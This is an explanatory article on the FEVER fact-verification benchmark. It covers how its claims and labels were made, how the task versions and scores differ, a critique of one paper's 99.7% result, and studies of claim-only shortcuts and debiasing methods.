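# Saturation of the FEVER fact-verification benchmark: what its high scores do and do not show

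## What does FEVER ask a system to do?

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a set of 185,445 short English claims that researchers use to test whether a computer program can check a statement against Wikipedia. A team from the University of Sheffield and Amazon Research Cambridge released it in 2018 and described how they built it in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). The program must label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" (NEI). For the first two labels, it must also point to the Wikipedia sentences that justify the label.

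Earlier collections of claims were small or lacked evidence that a program could use. The Fake News Challenge of 2017 used 300 claims. A set of 12,800 claims from the website PolitiFact was larger, but the journalists' reasons for their verdicts were not machine-readable. FEVER was large and included evidence that programs could use, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) still credits it with establishing the field's standard procedure. Published accuracies now range from roughly 80% to above 99%, depending on the version of the task. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse, so whether FEVER is saturated also depends largely on the version.

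### How annotators wrote the claims

FEVER's claims are based on a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues took 5,000 of the most visited pages and added the pages these linked to, for a total of about 50,000, but used only the introductions. An annotator saw one randomly chosen sentence from an introduction and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject.

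Claims that only trimmed and reworded the source sentence would have been trivial to check, while claims drawn freely from annotators' own knowledge would have been impossible to check against Wikipedia. As a compromise, the designers showed annotators the source sentence along with the opening sentence of every page it linked to. For instance, one source sentence listed India's neighbours. Using the opening sentence of the page on China, an annotator could write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

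The annotator then altered each claim in six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitution by a similar item | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitution by a dissimilar item | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
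| More specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| More general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

FEVER's lead designer, Thorne (2022), reports in the doctoral thesis *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* that each type of alteration accounts for 13.4% to 14.0% of the claims annotators wrote, and unaltered claims for 18.1%. When asked to negate a claim in trials, most annotators could think of little beyond inserting the word "not", so the designers changed the screen to highlight and discourage such negations.

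In FEVER, a different annotator labelled each claim after it was written, so altering a claim did not determine its label. An annotator who changed the country in a claim to say that Obama visited France did not have to find out whether he had, and he may well have. In SNLI, an earlier dataset, the writers composed sentences to fit the labels, with one that followed from a photo caption, one that contradicted it and one that did neither.

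### How other annotators labelled them

The annotator who labelled a claim knew which page it came from but not which sentence. The screen displayed the introduction of that page and the introductions of the pages it linked to, and the annotator could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. The designers advised spending no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Their guidelines define the labels roughly as follows:

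- Supported: the selected sentences, taken alone, give strong reason to believe the claim.
- Refuted: the selected sentences, taken alone, give strong reason to believe that the claim is false.
- NEI: no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, because it is too general or too specific. In practice annotators chose this label when they found no sentences that would do.

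Annotators could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the subject. Under the guidelines, a person who has won five Academy Awards has also won three. A page that introduces someone as an actor does not refute the claim that he is a lawyer, since people can hold more than one job. A different place of birth does refute a claim, since nobody has two. For the claim that Shakira is Canadian, a sentence calling her a Colombian singer is not enough to refute it, because she could have dual citizenship. Annotators were supposed to label the claim NEI unless they found more explicit evidence, but they did not always judge such cases the same way.

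FEVER's three labels resemble those of natural language inference, the older task of deciding whether one given sentence follows from another. FEVER's standard is weaker, though some researchers treat the two sets of labels as interchangeable. Writers for SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, had to produce sentences that were definitely true, definitely false or possibly true given a caption, whereas FEVER's annotators asked what a reasonable person would believe on the evidence. Thorne argues that under a stricter standard, annotators would have had to keep looking for facts to support their supporting facts, without end.

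The label "supported" means that Wikipedia backs a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues left the words "true" and "false" out of the labels because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting, and Thorne remarks in a footnote that the aim was "not to build a truth-teller machine" but to assess how a claim relates to its evidence. The guidelines told the claim writers that a source sentence might be inaccurate and that checking it was not their job. Wikipedia also contradicts itself. The designers found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. FEVER also uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which still backs the claim about India's populous neighbour although India's population has since overtaken China's.

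For every supported or refuted claim, the annotator recorded the sentences that justified the label, called the gold evidence. These sentences are grouped into sets, each with just enough sentences to support or refute the claim. A claim may have several sets, any one of which is sufficient. Most claims need only one sentence, but Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% need a combination of sentences, and that for 12.15% the evidence comes from more than one page.

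### Training, development and test claims

The designers split the claims into a training set, a development set for tuning systems, and a test set whose labels they withheld. They put all the claims written from the same Wikipedia page in the same set, so no test claim comes from a page that also supplied training claims.

| Set | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
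| Development | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |
| Test | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |

About 55% of the training claims are supported and only about 20% are refuted, so a program that always answered "supported" would be right on more than half of them. For the development and test sets, the designers discarded claims from the more common classes until all three classes were the same size, so the same program would be right on exactly a third of the test claims.

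FEVER scores are not always comparable, partly because "the FEVER test set" can refer to two sets of claims. The original paper split the development claims in half and called one half its test set, and it kept the 19,998 claims in the last row for a public competition. Researchers also report results on other FEVER claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), for example, uses 100 claims from the training set, in nearly equal numbers per label. Scores can also differ in how they count claims. The *Dataset Card for "fever"* on Hugging Face, where many researchers download the data, lists 311,431 training rows, more than twice the number of training claims. Each row pairs a claim with one piece of recorded evidence, so a claim with several pieces fills several rows, and a researcher who scores a model row by row counts some claims more than once.

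### One claim from start to finish

In the full task, a system gets a claim, such as "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA", and a copy of Wikipedia with 5,416,537 pages. It has to find the evidence and judge the claim against it. Most systems do this in three steps, which Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, call document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification.

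A system first retrieves relevant pages. *Reasoning Over Semantic-Level Graph for Fact Checking* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system typical of its period. It narrows the millions of pages by matching keywords, uses a neural network to sort out pages with ambiguous titles, and keeps the best ten. Two pages matter for this claim, the one on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and the one on Los Angeles County. Because the claim does not contain the words "Los Angeles", the system has to find the riots page from another name for the riots, and the county page from little more than the phrase "most populous county".

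Next the system scores every sentence on the ten pages for relevance to the claim and keeps the top five. These should include the sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and the one that describes the county as the most populous in the USA. Finally a classifier takes the claim and the five sentences and picks a label. Neither of the two key sentences is enough to verify the claim alone, so the classifier has to connect them through the county's name to reach the correct label, "supported".

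Errors carry forward, so if the county page is not among the first ten pages retrieved, no later step can recover it. The classifier may still answer "supported", by luck or because the underlying model already encodes some information about Los Angeles. How much credit that answer gets depends on the measure.

### Two ways to score the answer

Label accuracy is the share of claims that a system labels correctly, whatever evidence it returns. The FEVER score, as defined for the competition in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), is stricter. A supported or refuted claim counts as correct only if the system gives the right label and returns at least one complete set of gold evidence. An NEI claim has no gold evidence, so the right label is enough.

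Let *y* be a claim's correct label, *ŷ* the system's label, and *Ê* the set of sentences the system returned. Label accuracy is the fraction of all claims for which *ŷ* = *y*. The FEVER score is the fraction of all claims for which *ŷ* = *y* and either *y* = NEI or *E* ⊆ *Ê* for some gold set *E*.

Here is how three possible answers to the Rodney King claim would fare:

| Label given | Sentences returned | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
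|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Riots sentence, county sentence, three irrelevant ones | 1 | 1 |
| Supported | Riots sentence, four irrelevant ones | 1 | 0 |
| NEI | Any | 0 | 0 |

The middle row passes on label accuracy but fails on the FEVER score. This happened on about 19% of claims with the designers' first system, which labelled 50.91% of claims correctly but scored 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right.

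The system loses no points for the three irrelevant sentences in the top row. Thorne explains that annotators could not have recorded every sentence that might serve as evidence, so it would be unfair to penalise a system for returning others. To stop systems from exploiting this by returning whole pages, the scorer counts only five sentences per claim. The scoring can still be unfair, because a system gets no point for finding a good sentence that no annotator recorded.

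The FEVER score cannot exceed label accuracy, and the two can differ only on supported and refuted claims. A program that labels every claim NEI, without retrieving anything from Wikipedia, gets 33.33% on both.

Thorne's main reason for requiring evidence is that human fact-checkers have to find their evidence before they judge a claim, and a test that supplies the evidence leaves out that work. The returned sentences also let readers check the label and let researchers see whether a system was looking at the right material. But Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, a benchmark that combines FEVER with ten other datasets, point out that the evidence may come from a different system than the one that chose the label, and that this is hard to detect. The FEVER score therefore shows whether the right sentences and the right label were returned together, but not whether the label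 came from reading the sentences.

### Three versions of the task

The full task is the one above: the system starts from the claim alone and has to find its evidence in Wikipedia before labelling.

In the gold-evidence setting, the system receives the annotators' sentences along with the claim. For the Rodney King claim, it receives both sentences and has only the last of the three steps left to do. Thorne and colleagues ran their own classifiers this way in 2018 to test that step in isolation. Thorne notes that the FEVER score then equals label accuracy. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so the researcher must supply other text in its place.

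The setting is convenient and remains popular. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests its method on 2,287 FEVER claims that come with verified evidence sentences and are labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. *GSAR* (2026) uses a release of FEVER that stores each claim and its gold evidence in a single row. In its smaller experiment, the searchable collection contains only 109 passages (50 claims and their 59 gold evidence sentences), compared with 5.4 million pages in the full FEVER task.

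The two-way setting drops the NEI claims and leaves only supported and refuted. KILT is the best-known example. Petroni and colleagues included only items whose answer is in their August 2019 copy of Wikipedia, and left recognising unanswerable items for future work. Random guessing in this setting gets half the claims right instead of a third. More importantly, a system never has to recognise that its evidence is insufficient, so it can choose a label based on any hint in either direction.

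These choices are independent. A two-way test may leave the system to search for evidence, as KILT does, or give it the gold evidence, which makes the task easier still. Researchers sometimes confuse the versions. Bekoulis and colleagues define the FEVER score correctly in their review, but write in its introduction that systems had reached a FEVER score of 86.74. That figure comes from KILT, where it is accuracy on two labels with no evidence required. The same system scored 47.68 when Petroni and colleagues also required it to find the right Wikipedia pages. That is not a FEVER score either, because the FEVER score requires a system to find the right sentences within those pages.

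## How high are FEVER scores, and which version of the task do they measure?

Systems score higher on FEVER when they get more help. Alege (2026), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, reports the highest score, 99.7% of claims labeled correctly, for a system whose evidence is already filed under each claim's number. The table sorts the main results by version of the task.

| Version of the task | System | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
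|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, half of the development claims | Designers' baseline, 2018 | 50.91% | 31.87% |
| Full task, competition claims | Designers' baseline, 2018 | 48.84% | 27.45% |
| Full task, competition claims | UNC-NLP, competition winner, 2018 | 68.21% | 64.21% |
| Full task, competition claims | ProoFVer, 2022 | 79.47% | 76.82% |
| Two-way, system searches (KILT) | System tested by Petroni and colleagues, 2020 | 86.74% | not measured |
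| Gold evidence, three labels | RoBERTa | 88.93% | same |
| Gold evidence, two-way | RoBERTa | 92.24% | same |
| Evidence filed under each claim, 1,800 claims | Alege, 2026 | 99.7% | not measured |

### Full-task scores since 2018

Thorne and colleagues' baseline scored lower on the competition claims than in its original test. Later systems were tested on the competition claims, so the lower pair of scores is the right starting point for measuring progress.

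The baseline looks for pages and sentences that share words with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. Thorne and colleagues reported that 19 of the 23 teams in the July 2018 competition beat this baseline. The winning team, UNC-NLP, kept the same three steps but improved each one. Its system matched keywords in the claim against page titles and used page-view counts to rank the pages. One neural network then selected sentences and another chose the label. The system's FEVER score was 64.21%, more than double the baseline's 27.45%.

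The competition results also include evidence recall, which is the share of supported and refuted claims for which a system returned a complete set of gold evidence. UNC-NLP's was 70.91%. NEI claims need no evidence and make up a third of the test set, so UNC-NLP met the evidence requirement on 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.7091) = 80.6% of all claims. Together with its two scores, this shows where the system lost its points:

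| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence complete, or none needed | 64.2% | 16.4% |
| Evidence incomplete | 4.0% | 15.4% |

Better search could have raised the system's score by at most the 19.4 points in the bottom row. The system lost another 16.4 points by mislabelling claims for which it had the gold evidence or needed none, so its search and judgement were weak to a similar degree.

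A system that labelled every claim NEI would have placed 16th, ahead of nine of the 24 entries in the final ranking, including the baseline.

ProoFVer (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2022) gained another 11 points of label accuracy. It splits the claim into short spans, pairs each with a span of the evidence, and assigns each pair a logical relation. The sequence of relations then determines the label. Its label accuracy is only 2.65 points above its FEVER score, compared with 21.39 points for the baseline, so when its label was right, it had nearly always returned the right evidence too (or the claim needed none). Its results are among the best published for the full task, where the top label accuracies are close to 80%.

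### How much do the easier versions add?

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labels 88.93% of claims correctly when researchers train it on FEVER and give it the gold evidence. That is about nine points above ProoFVer. The gap shows only roughly how much accuracy systems lose when they have to search for the evidence themselves, because the two systems also differ in other ways and the researcher has to choose some text to go with the NEI claims.

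When researchers also drop the NEI claims, RoBERTa's accuracy rises to 92.24%. Much of that rise could come simply from having fewer labels to choose from. One way to allow for guessing is to ask how much of the distance between chance (a third or a half, if the labels are equally common) and a perfect score the system covers:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This comes to 83.4% for the three-way result and 84.5% for the two-way one. On this measure the 3.3-point gain shrinks to about one point.

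The KILT result has the same advantage, so its seven-point lead over ProoFVer does not show progress on the full task.

### How did one system reach 99.7%?

Alege's Latent Posterior Factors (LPF) system combines several pieces of evidence about one subject, such as audit reports on a company's tax compliance. A ready-made language model first turns each piece of evidence into a list of 384 numbers. A small neural network compresses the list into a probability distribution, which is wide if the evidence is ambiguous and narrow if it is clear. A second network converts samples from that distribution into probabilities for three labels. LPF then combines the probabilities from all the evidence, giving less weight to uncertain pieces.

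Seven of the eight datasets in the paper are synthetic, and FEVER is the only established benchmark. To fit it into the same software, Alege mapped "supported" to high compliance, "refuted" to low and NEI to medium. These are some of the results:

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LPF, both variants | 99.7% | 0.997 |
| Simple averaging, without LPF's combining step | 99.7% | 0.997 |
| BERT, an older language model, trained on the evidence | 95.2% | 0.951 |
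| Evidential deep learning, both variants | 50.2% | 0.223 |
| Graph neural network | 22.8% | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-32B, without training on FEVER | 62.0% | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, without training on FEVER | 44.0% | 0.440 |

In the second row, simple averaging does just as well as LPF's new way of combining evidence. The method therefore cannot be what makes the score so high, which is a reason to look at the data. Alege describes FEVER as the easiest of the eight datasets and attributes the score to clean, unambiguous evidence with strong signals of whether a claim follows from it.

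Alege also compares the result with systems from 2020 that supposedly reached 89–91% by searching for evidence and then judging it. That range is far above the full-task results in the first table and closer to what RoBERTa gets with gold evidence. Alege cautions that the comparison is limited because LPF ran on 1,800 claims and the others on the full test set, but the difference in evidence matters more.

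### What evidence did it have?

LPF uses an index that maps each claim's number to the evidence stored for that claim, so it does not search Wikipedia. Alege prefers this lookup because ordinary search returns noisy results. The lookup is reasonable for a company's own files, but it removes the search step, which accounted for up to 19 of the points UNC-NLP lost.

It is less clear what the stored evidence was. The only FEVER claim that Alege prints with its evidence is "South Korea has a highly educated white collar workforce", which is labelled NEI and paired with a sentence about South Korea's population density. FEVER records no gold evidence for NEI claims, so somebody must have added this sentence, but Alege does not explain who or how. It would count as near-miss evidence, since it is about the right country but does not settle the claim. One example does not show that the other NEI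 claims came with similar text.

The number of pieces of evidence is also puzzling. The South Korea example has one, but Alege prints records of three FEVER predictions, one of them for an NEI claim, and each uses five. Most FEVER claims need only one sentence. The extra pieces could be more Wikipedia sentences, repeats, or text written for the experiment.

It is also unclear whether LPF received the claim at all. Alege lists a piece of evidence, the name of the property to predict, and the correct label as the training inputs, but does not list the claim. The description of the BERT baseline likewise mentions only the evidence texts, joined together.

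If that description is complete, the result could not have come from genuine Wikipedia sentences. A sentence that gives a woman's birthplace as Paris supports the claim that she was born in Paris and refutes the claim that she was born in Rome, so nobody could choose between "supported" and "refuted" from the sentence alone. Such pairs of claims should be common in FEVER, because its annotators wrote several altered claims from each source sentence.

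During training, LPF learns from one piece of evidence at a time. At this stage it reached 99.9% on FEVER's validation claims, compared with only 84% to 86% on the seven synthetic datasets. A single piece of FEVER evidence apparently revealed the label almost every time.

There are several possible explanations:

- The stored text may have included the claim as well as the evidence.
- It may have contained wording that differed by label, so that the network learned to recognise the wording.
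- The same sentences may have appeared in training and testing. Alege keeps all the evidence for one claim in the same split, but that does not stop two claims in different splits from sharing a sentence.

Alege also says that FEVER used "a different training configuration" but doesn't describe it, so LPF may have received the claim in some other way. But even a system given both the claim and the gold evidence is unlikely to reach 99.7%. RoBERTa, a much larger network than LPF's, scored 88.93% with both, and some of FEVER's labels are wrong, so a perfect judge of evidence would disagree with them.

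The paper therefore shows that LPF was given its evidence and matched nearly all the labels in this test set. Evidence leakage is the most likely reason the score is so high, but this is inferred from the description, and only the processed data could confirm it.

### Which claims were in the test?

Alege does not explain how the 1,800 test claims were chosen. FEVER's official development and test sets have equal numbers of each label, but the results show that Alege's test set did not.

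The evidence comes from the weakest systems in the table. Suppose a classifier gives every claim the same label, and that label is correct for a share *p* of the claims. Its accuracy is *p*. For that label, its precision (the share of its answers that are right) is also *p*, and its recall (the share of such claims that it finds) is 1. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For the two labels that the classifier never uses, F1 is zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the three labels:

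macro-F1 = (1/3) × 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

| System | Reported accuracy | Reported F1 | Macro-F1 if it always gave one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.502 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Graph neural network | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Any one-label classifier on a balanced set | 0.333 | not applicable | 0.167 |

Both systems' scores fit the formula to three decimal places. Each system almost certainly gave a single label to all or nearly all claims, and those labels made up about 50% and 23% of the test set. On an official set, both would have scored 33%.

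Alege's table of LPF's right and wrong answers leads to the same conclusion. Its rows add up to 899 supported claims (49.9%), 488 NEI (27.1%) and 413 refuted (22.9%). These shares differ by a few claims from those implied by the two weak systems. The mix does not match the training set either. A random sample of 1,800 training claims would have about 990 supported ones, and that number would rarely vary by more than about 40.

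A program that always answers "supported" would get about half the claims right here, whereas 50% accuracy would be well above chance on the official test set. The imbalance therefore changes what the other scores mean, but it does not explain the 99.7%.

### Were there five errors or eight?

Alege reports five errors in 1,800 claims, or 99.72% accuracy. But the paper's list of errors adds up to seven, and its table of right and wrong answers contains eight errors. The introduction gives a different accuracy for FEVER, 92.3%, with no indication of which experiment it comes from.

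The small discrepancies probably come from mixing different training runs. Alege trained the system repeatedly from different random starting points (seeds), and one table lists the accuracy of 15 of these runs. They are almost certainly FEVER runs, although they are captioned as tax compliance results. Every accuracy in the table matches a whole number of errors out of 1,800, from five to eight. The tax compliance test set has only 135 companies, so a single error would lower accuracy to 99.26%, and values in the table such as 99.72% and 99.67% would be impossible.

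Alege's stated rule was to use the seed with the highest accuracy on the validation claims, and the paper names seed 2025 for FEVER. But the FEVER results come from seed 456, which tied for the lowest validation accuracy among the seeds listed and for the highest test accuracy. If Alege chose this run for its test score, that inflated the result by at most three claims in 1,800. All 15 runs scored above 99.5%, so the high score is stable across runs, though this doesn't explain what causes it.

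### Why did the language models do so badly?

The scores of 44% and 62% are weak evidence that large language models cannot do a task that a small network does almost perfectly. To save money, Alege tested each language model on only 50 claims, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Llama-3.3-70B got 22 right (44%), Qwen3-32B got 31 (62%), GPT-OSS-120B got 27 and Kimi-K2 got 28. All four are open-weight models released in 2024 or 2025, well behind the best models of late 2026.

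The prompt may also have left out the claim. Alege's template contains an instruction to assess a task "based on the following evidence", the evidence itself, and a request for a label, a confidence and a short explanation. It has a slot for a task description but none for a claim. The claim may have gone into the task description, but Alege does not print a completed FEVER prompt that would confirm this. If it did not, the models had to decide whether a population figure supported or refuted a claim they had not seen.

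The results on the tax compliance data fit this explanation. The same four models scored between 93.9% and 98.0% on that data, about as well as LPF. Unlike a FEVER question, a compliance question makes sense without a separate claim, because the evidence describes the company that the model has to assess.

Training could account for the rest of the gap. LPF had about 145,000 labelled claims to learn from, while the language models had no examples. If some feature of the stored text gave away the labels, only LPF could have learned which label it indicated.

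### Which versions are saturated?

Alege's version is saturated. Three systems are tied at 99.7%, and the difference between five errors and eight could easily be due to chance. A better system could get at most a few more claims right, too few to tell from the score that it was better.

Judging by its published scores, the full task is not saturated. ProoFVer mislabels about one claim in five. The competition set is large enough to detect small improvements, since chance moves a score near 80% by only about half a point either way. Wrong labels put the highest achievable score somewhat below 100%, but the benchmark still separates systems clearly, with the 2018 winner and ProoFVer 11 points apart.

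It is harder to tell whether the gold-evidence versions are saturated. RoBERTa mislabels 11% of claims with three labels and 8% with two, but it is a 2019 model, and a stronger one would probably mislabel fewer. On the full task, a score near 80% shows that published systems left room for improvement. But ProoFVer is from 2022, and AI systems have improved enormously since then, so the best current models might make far fewer errors.

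## Can the claims be labelled without reading the evidence?

A system can often label a FEVER claim correctly from the claim alone. The wording may hint at the label, or a language model may already have the relevant fact in its weights. Either way, the score goes up even though the system hasn't judged the claim against evidence, which is the ability FEVER was designed to test.

Researchers measure this with a claim-only baseline, a classifier that sees the claims and no evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained several and compared them with classifiers that also saw evidence. These are the results on FEVER's development claims, with three labels:

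| Classifier | Input | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same label every time | None | 33.3% |
| Decomposable attention, the designers' 2018 classifier | Claim and evidence | 52.1% |
| InferSent, random word vectors | Claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | Claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | Claim | 61.7% |
| NSMN, from the winning 2018 entry | Claim and evidence | 69.7% |

BERT, given the claims without any evidence, scored almost ten points higher than the FEVER designers' classifier and came within eight points of the network that won the 2018 competition.

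The FEVER score offers only limited protection, because anyone could attach a search program's sentences to labels from a claim-only classifier.

### Which phrases give the label away?

To find the hints, Schuster and colleagues looked for pairs of words that occur unusually often with one label. The simplest measure is the share of a phrase's occurrences that have the label, but a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, would score 100% and be useless to a classifier. They therefore used local mutual information (LMI), which also takes account of how common the phrase is. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*:

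LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

Here *p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of *w* in claims labelled *l*. The term *p*(*l* | *w*) is the share of *w*'s occurrences that are in claims labelled *l*, and *p*(*l*) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in such claims.

For example, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set are in refuted claims, although only about 20.5% of training claims are refuted. The ratio is 0.83 / 0.205, or about 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. The published LMI is 1,478 millionths, which implies that *p*(*w*, *l*) is about 1,057 millionths, so roughly one in every 950 word pairs in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted claim. A phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would have a slightly larger logarithm, 1.58, but if the training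 claims contain about a million word pairs, its LMI would be less than two millionths.

| Phrase | LMI in training (millionths) | Refuted, training | Refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |
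| *All claims* | | *20%* | *33%* |

The pattern carries over from the training claims to the development claims, so a classifier that learns it scores higher in testing. Most of these phrases are negations, and Schuster and colleagues attribute this to how annotators turned true claims into false ones. Because the designers discouraged a plain "not", some annotators may have switched to "failed to" or "refused to", which predict the label just as well.

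The hints for the other two labels are weaker. Claims containing "at least" are supported 72% of the time in training but only 48% in development. The top phrases for NEI in training include the names Will Ferrell, Wyatt Earp and Tim Rice, none of which occurs in the development claims. The designers kept all claims from one Wikipedia page in the same set, which probably explains why the names are absent and stops classifiers from benefiting from them.

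Schuster and colleagues also counted how many development claims contain one of the 1,000 phrases most strongly tied to the claim's own label. They found such phrases in 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims, or about 28% overall.

Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, were less critical and called the dataset "somewhat free of superficial artefacts". In samples with equal numbers of each label, they found that 86% of claims with "not" and 90% of claims with "only" were refuted. But each word appears in about 4% of claims, whereas "not" appeared in 64% of the items in a dataset of arguments that they used for comparison.

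A classifier that answered "refuted" whenever it saw either of those two words and guessed the rest of the time would gain 0.04 × (0.86 − 0.33) + 0.04 × (0.90 − 0.33), or about four points over chance. Claim-only BERT gained 28. The two papers are therefore compatible, because a trained classifier can combine many weaker hints even if no single word is enough to compromise FEVER. Schulte and colleagues found some of these hints in very common words. In their samples, 53% of claims with "to" were refuted and 49% of claims with "and" were supported, where a third would be expected.

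### Is it the wording or knowledge of the world?

BERT was trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER, so some of its 61.7% accuracy could come from facts it had already learned rather than from the claims' phrasing. To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues tested InferSent, an older classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers. In one version, the numbers came from GloVe, which derives them from a large body of text so that related words, such as "Paris" and "France", get related numbers. In the other version, the numbers were random, so the classifier could learn only from the FEVER claims.

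The version with random embeddings still scored 54.1%, nearly 21 points above chance and about three quarters of BERT's margin over chance. GloVe added 3.2 points, but that gain may not come from world knowledge, since GloVe also helps a classifier treat words like "refused" and "declined" alike. For the classifiers of 2019, these results support Schuster and colleagues' conclusion that world knowledge was probably not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeeded.

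### A test on which the claim is no help

A claim-only baseline shows what score is possible without evidence. It does not show that a classifier with evidence ignores it, because such a classifier might read the evidence even when the claim would have been enough. Schuster and colleagues therefore built a symmetric test set, in which neither the wording nor prior knowledge can help. They made it from real FEVER claims in three steps:

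1. Take a claim and its gold evidence. "Aristotle spent time in Athens" is supported by a sentence about his years at Plato's Academy there.
2. Write a new claim and new evidence that contradict the originals but have the same relation to each other. The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and the new evidence, which is false, describes him as never having gone there.
3. Pair each claim with the other's evidence, which reverses the label.

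| | Real evidence: he studied in Athens | Invented evidence: he never went there |
|---|---|---|
| "Aristotle spent time in Athens" | Supported | Refuted |
| "Aristotle did not visit Athens" | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim now appears once with each label. A classifier that ignores the evidence must give a claim the same answer both times, so it is right at most once. Phrases such as "did not" no longer help it, and neither does background knowledge, such as where Aristotle lived.

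The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals that NSMN had labelled correctly. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so errors in the new pairs cannot explain a large drop in scores. The drop was large:

| Classifier | FEVER development claims, two labels | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

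The right-hand column leaves out the original pairs, so 50% is the wrong baseline for its scores of 56% to 59%. If it covers the other three pairs in each group of four, a classifier that ignored the evidence and labelled the original pair correctly would score 33%. It would mislabel the same claim when paired with the opposite evidence, and would label one of the two remaining pairs correctly. On that reading, the three classifiers did use the evidence, though much less reliably than their FEVER scores suggested.

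Some of the drop may also come from differences between the new evidence and the Wikipedia sentences in the training data. People wrote the new evidence for the test, and it is often false.

### Can training remove the habit?

Schuster and colleagues tried giving more weight to training claims whose labels go against the hints in their wording. Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not", and 83 of them are refuted. If each of the other 17 counts about ten times as much as a refuted claim, the refuted ones make up only a third of the total weight, and the phrase no longer points to any label.

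Real claims contain several phrases, so the weights have to be chosen together. Each training claim *i* gets an extra weight *α<sub>i</sub>* of zero or more. For each phrase, the method computes, among the claims containing it, the weighted share with each label, and takes the largest. It then chooses the weights that minimise the sum of these largest shares, with a penalty for large weights. During training, the error on claim *i* is multiplied by 1 + *α<sub>i</sub>*. Reweighting lowered the refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%.

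Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a claim-only classifier to identify the easy claims. In their "product of experts" method, the claim-only classifier and the main classifier each give a probability to every label. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one:

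*p*(label) = *p*<sub>claim-only</sub>(label) × *p*<sub>main</sub>(label) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

Training adjusts the main classifier to improve this combined answer. Suppose a refuted claim contains "failed to", the claim-only classifier gives "refuted" a probability of 90%, and the main classifier still gives each label a third. The combined probability of "refuted" is already 90%, so training on this claim changes the main classifier little. If a claim with the same phrase is supported, the combined answer is badly wrong, so training changes the main classifier much more, and it can correct the error only by using the evidence. After training, the researchers discard the claim-only classifier.

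Their second method, debiased focal loss, reduces the penalty for errors on a claim instead of using the multiplication. The more confidently the claim-only classifier labels the claim correctly, the smaller the penalty.

Both methods require researchers to know that the bias lies in the claim. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement by replacing the claim-only classifier with a very small language model that saw both claim and evidence, on the theory that a weak model learns mostly shortcuts. The small model scored 69.4% on FEVER's development claims but 43.1% on the symmetric test. The second score is below the 50% expected from guessing, as expected if the model relies on shortcuts that work on the original claims but mislead it on the new pairs.

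| Method | Network | FEVER development claims | Symmetric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | ESIM | 80.8% → 76.0% | 55.9% → 59.3% |
| Reweighting | BERT | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT | 86.0% → 83.1% | 56.5% → 64.0% |
| Product of experts, claim-only | BERT | 86.0% → 86.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Product of experts, small model | BERT | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |

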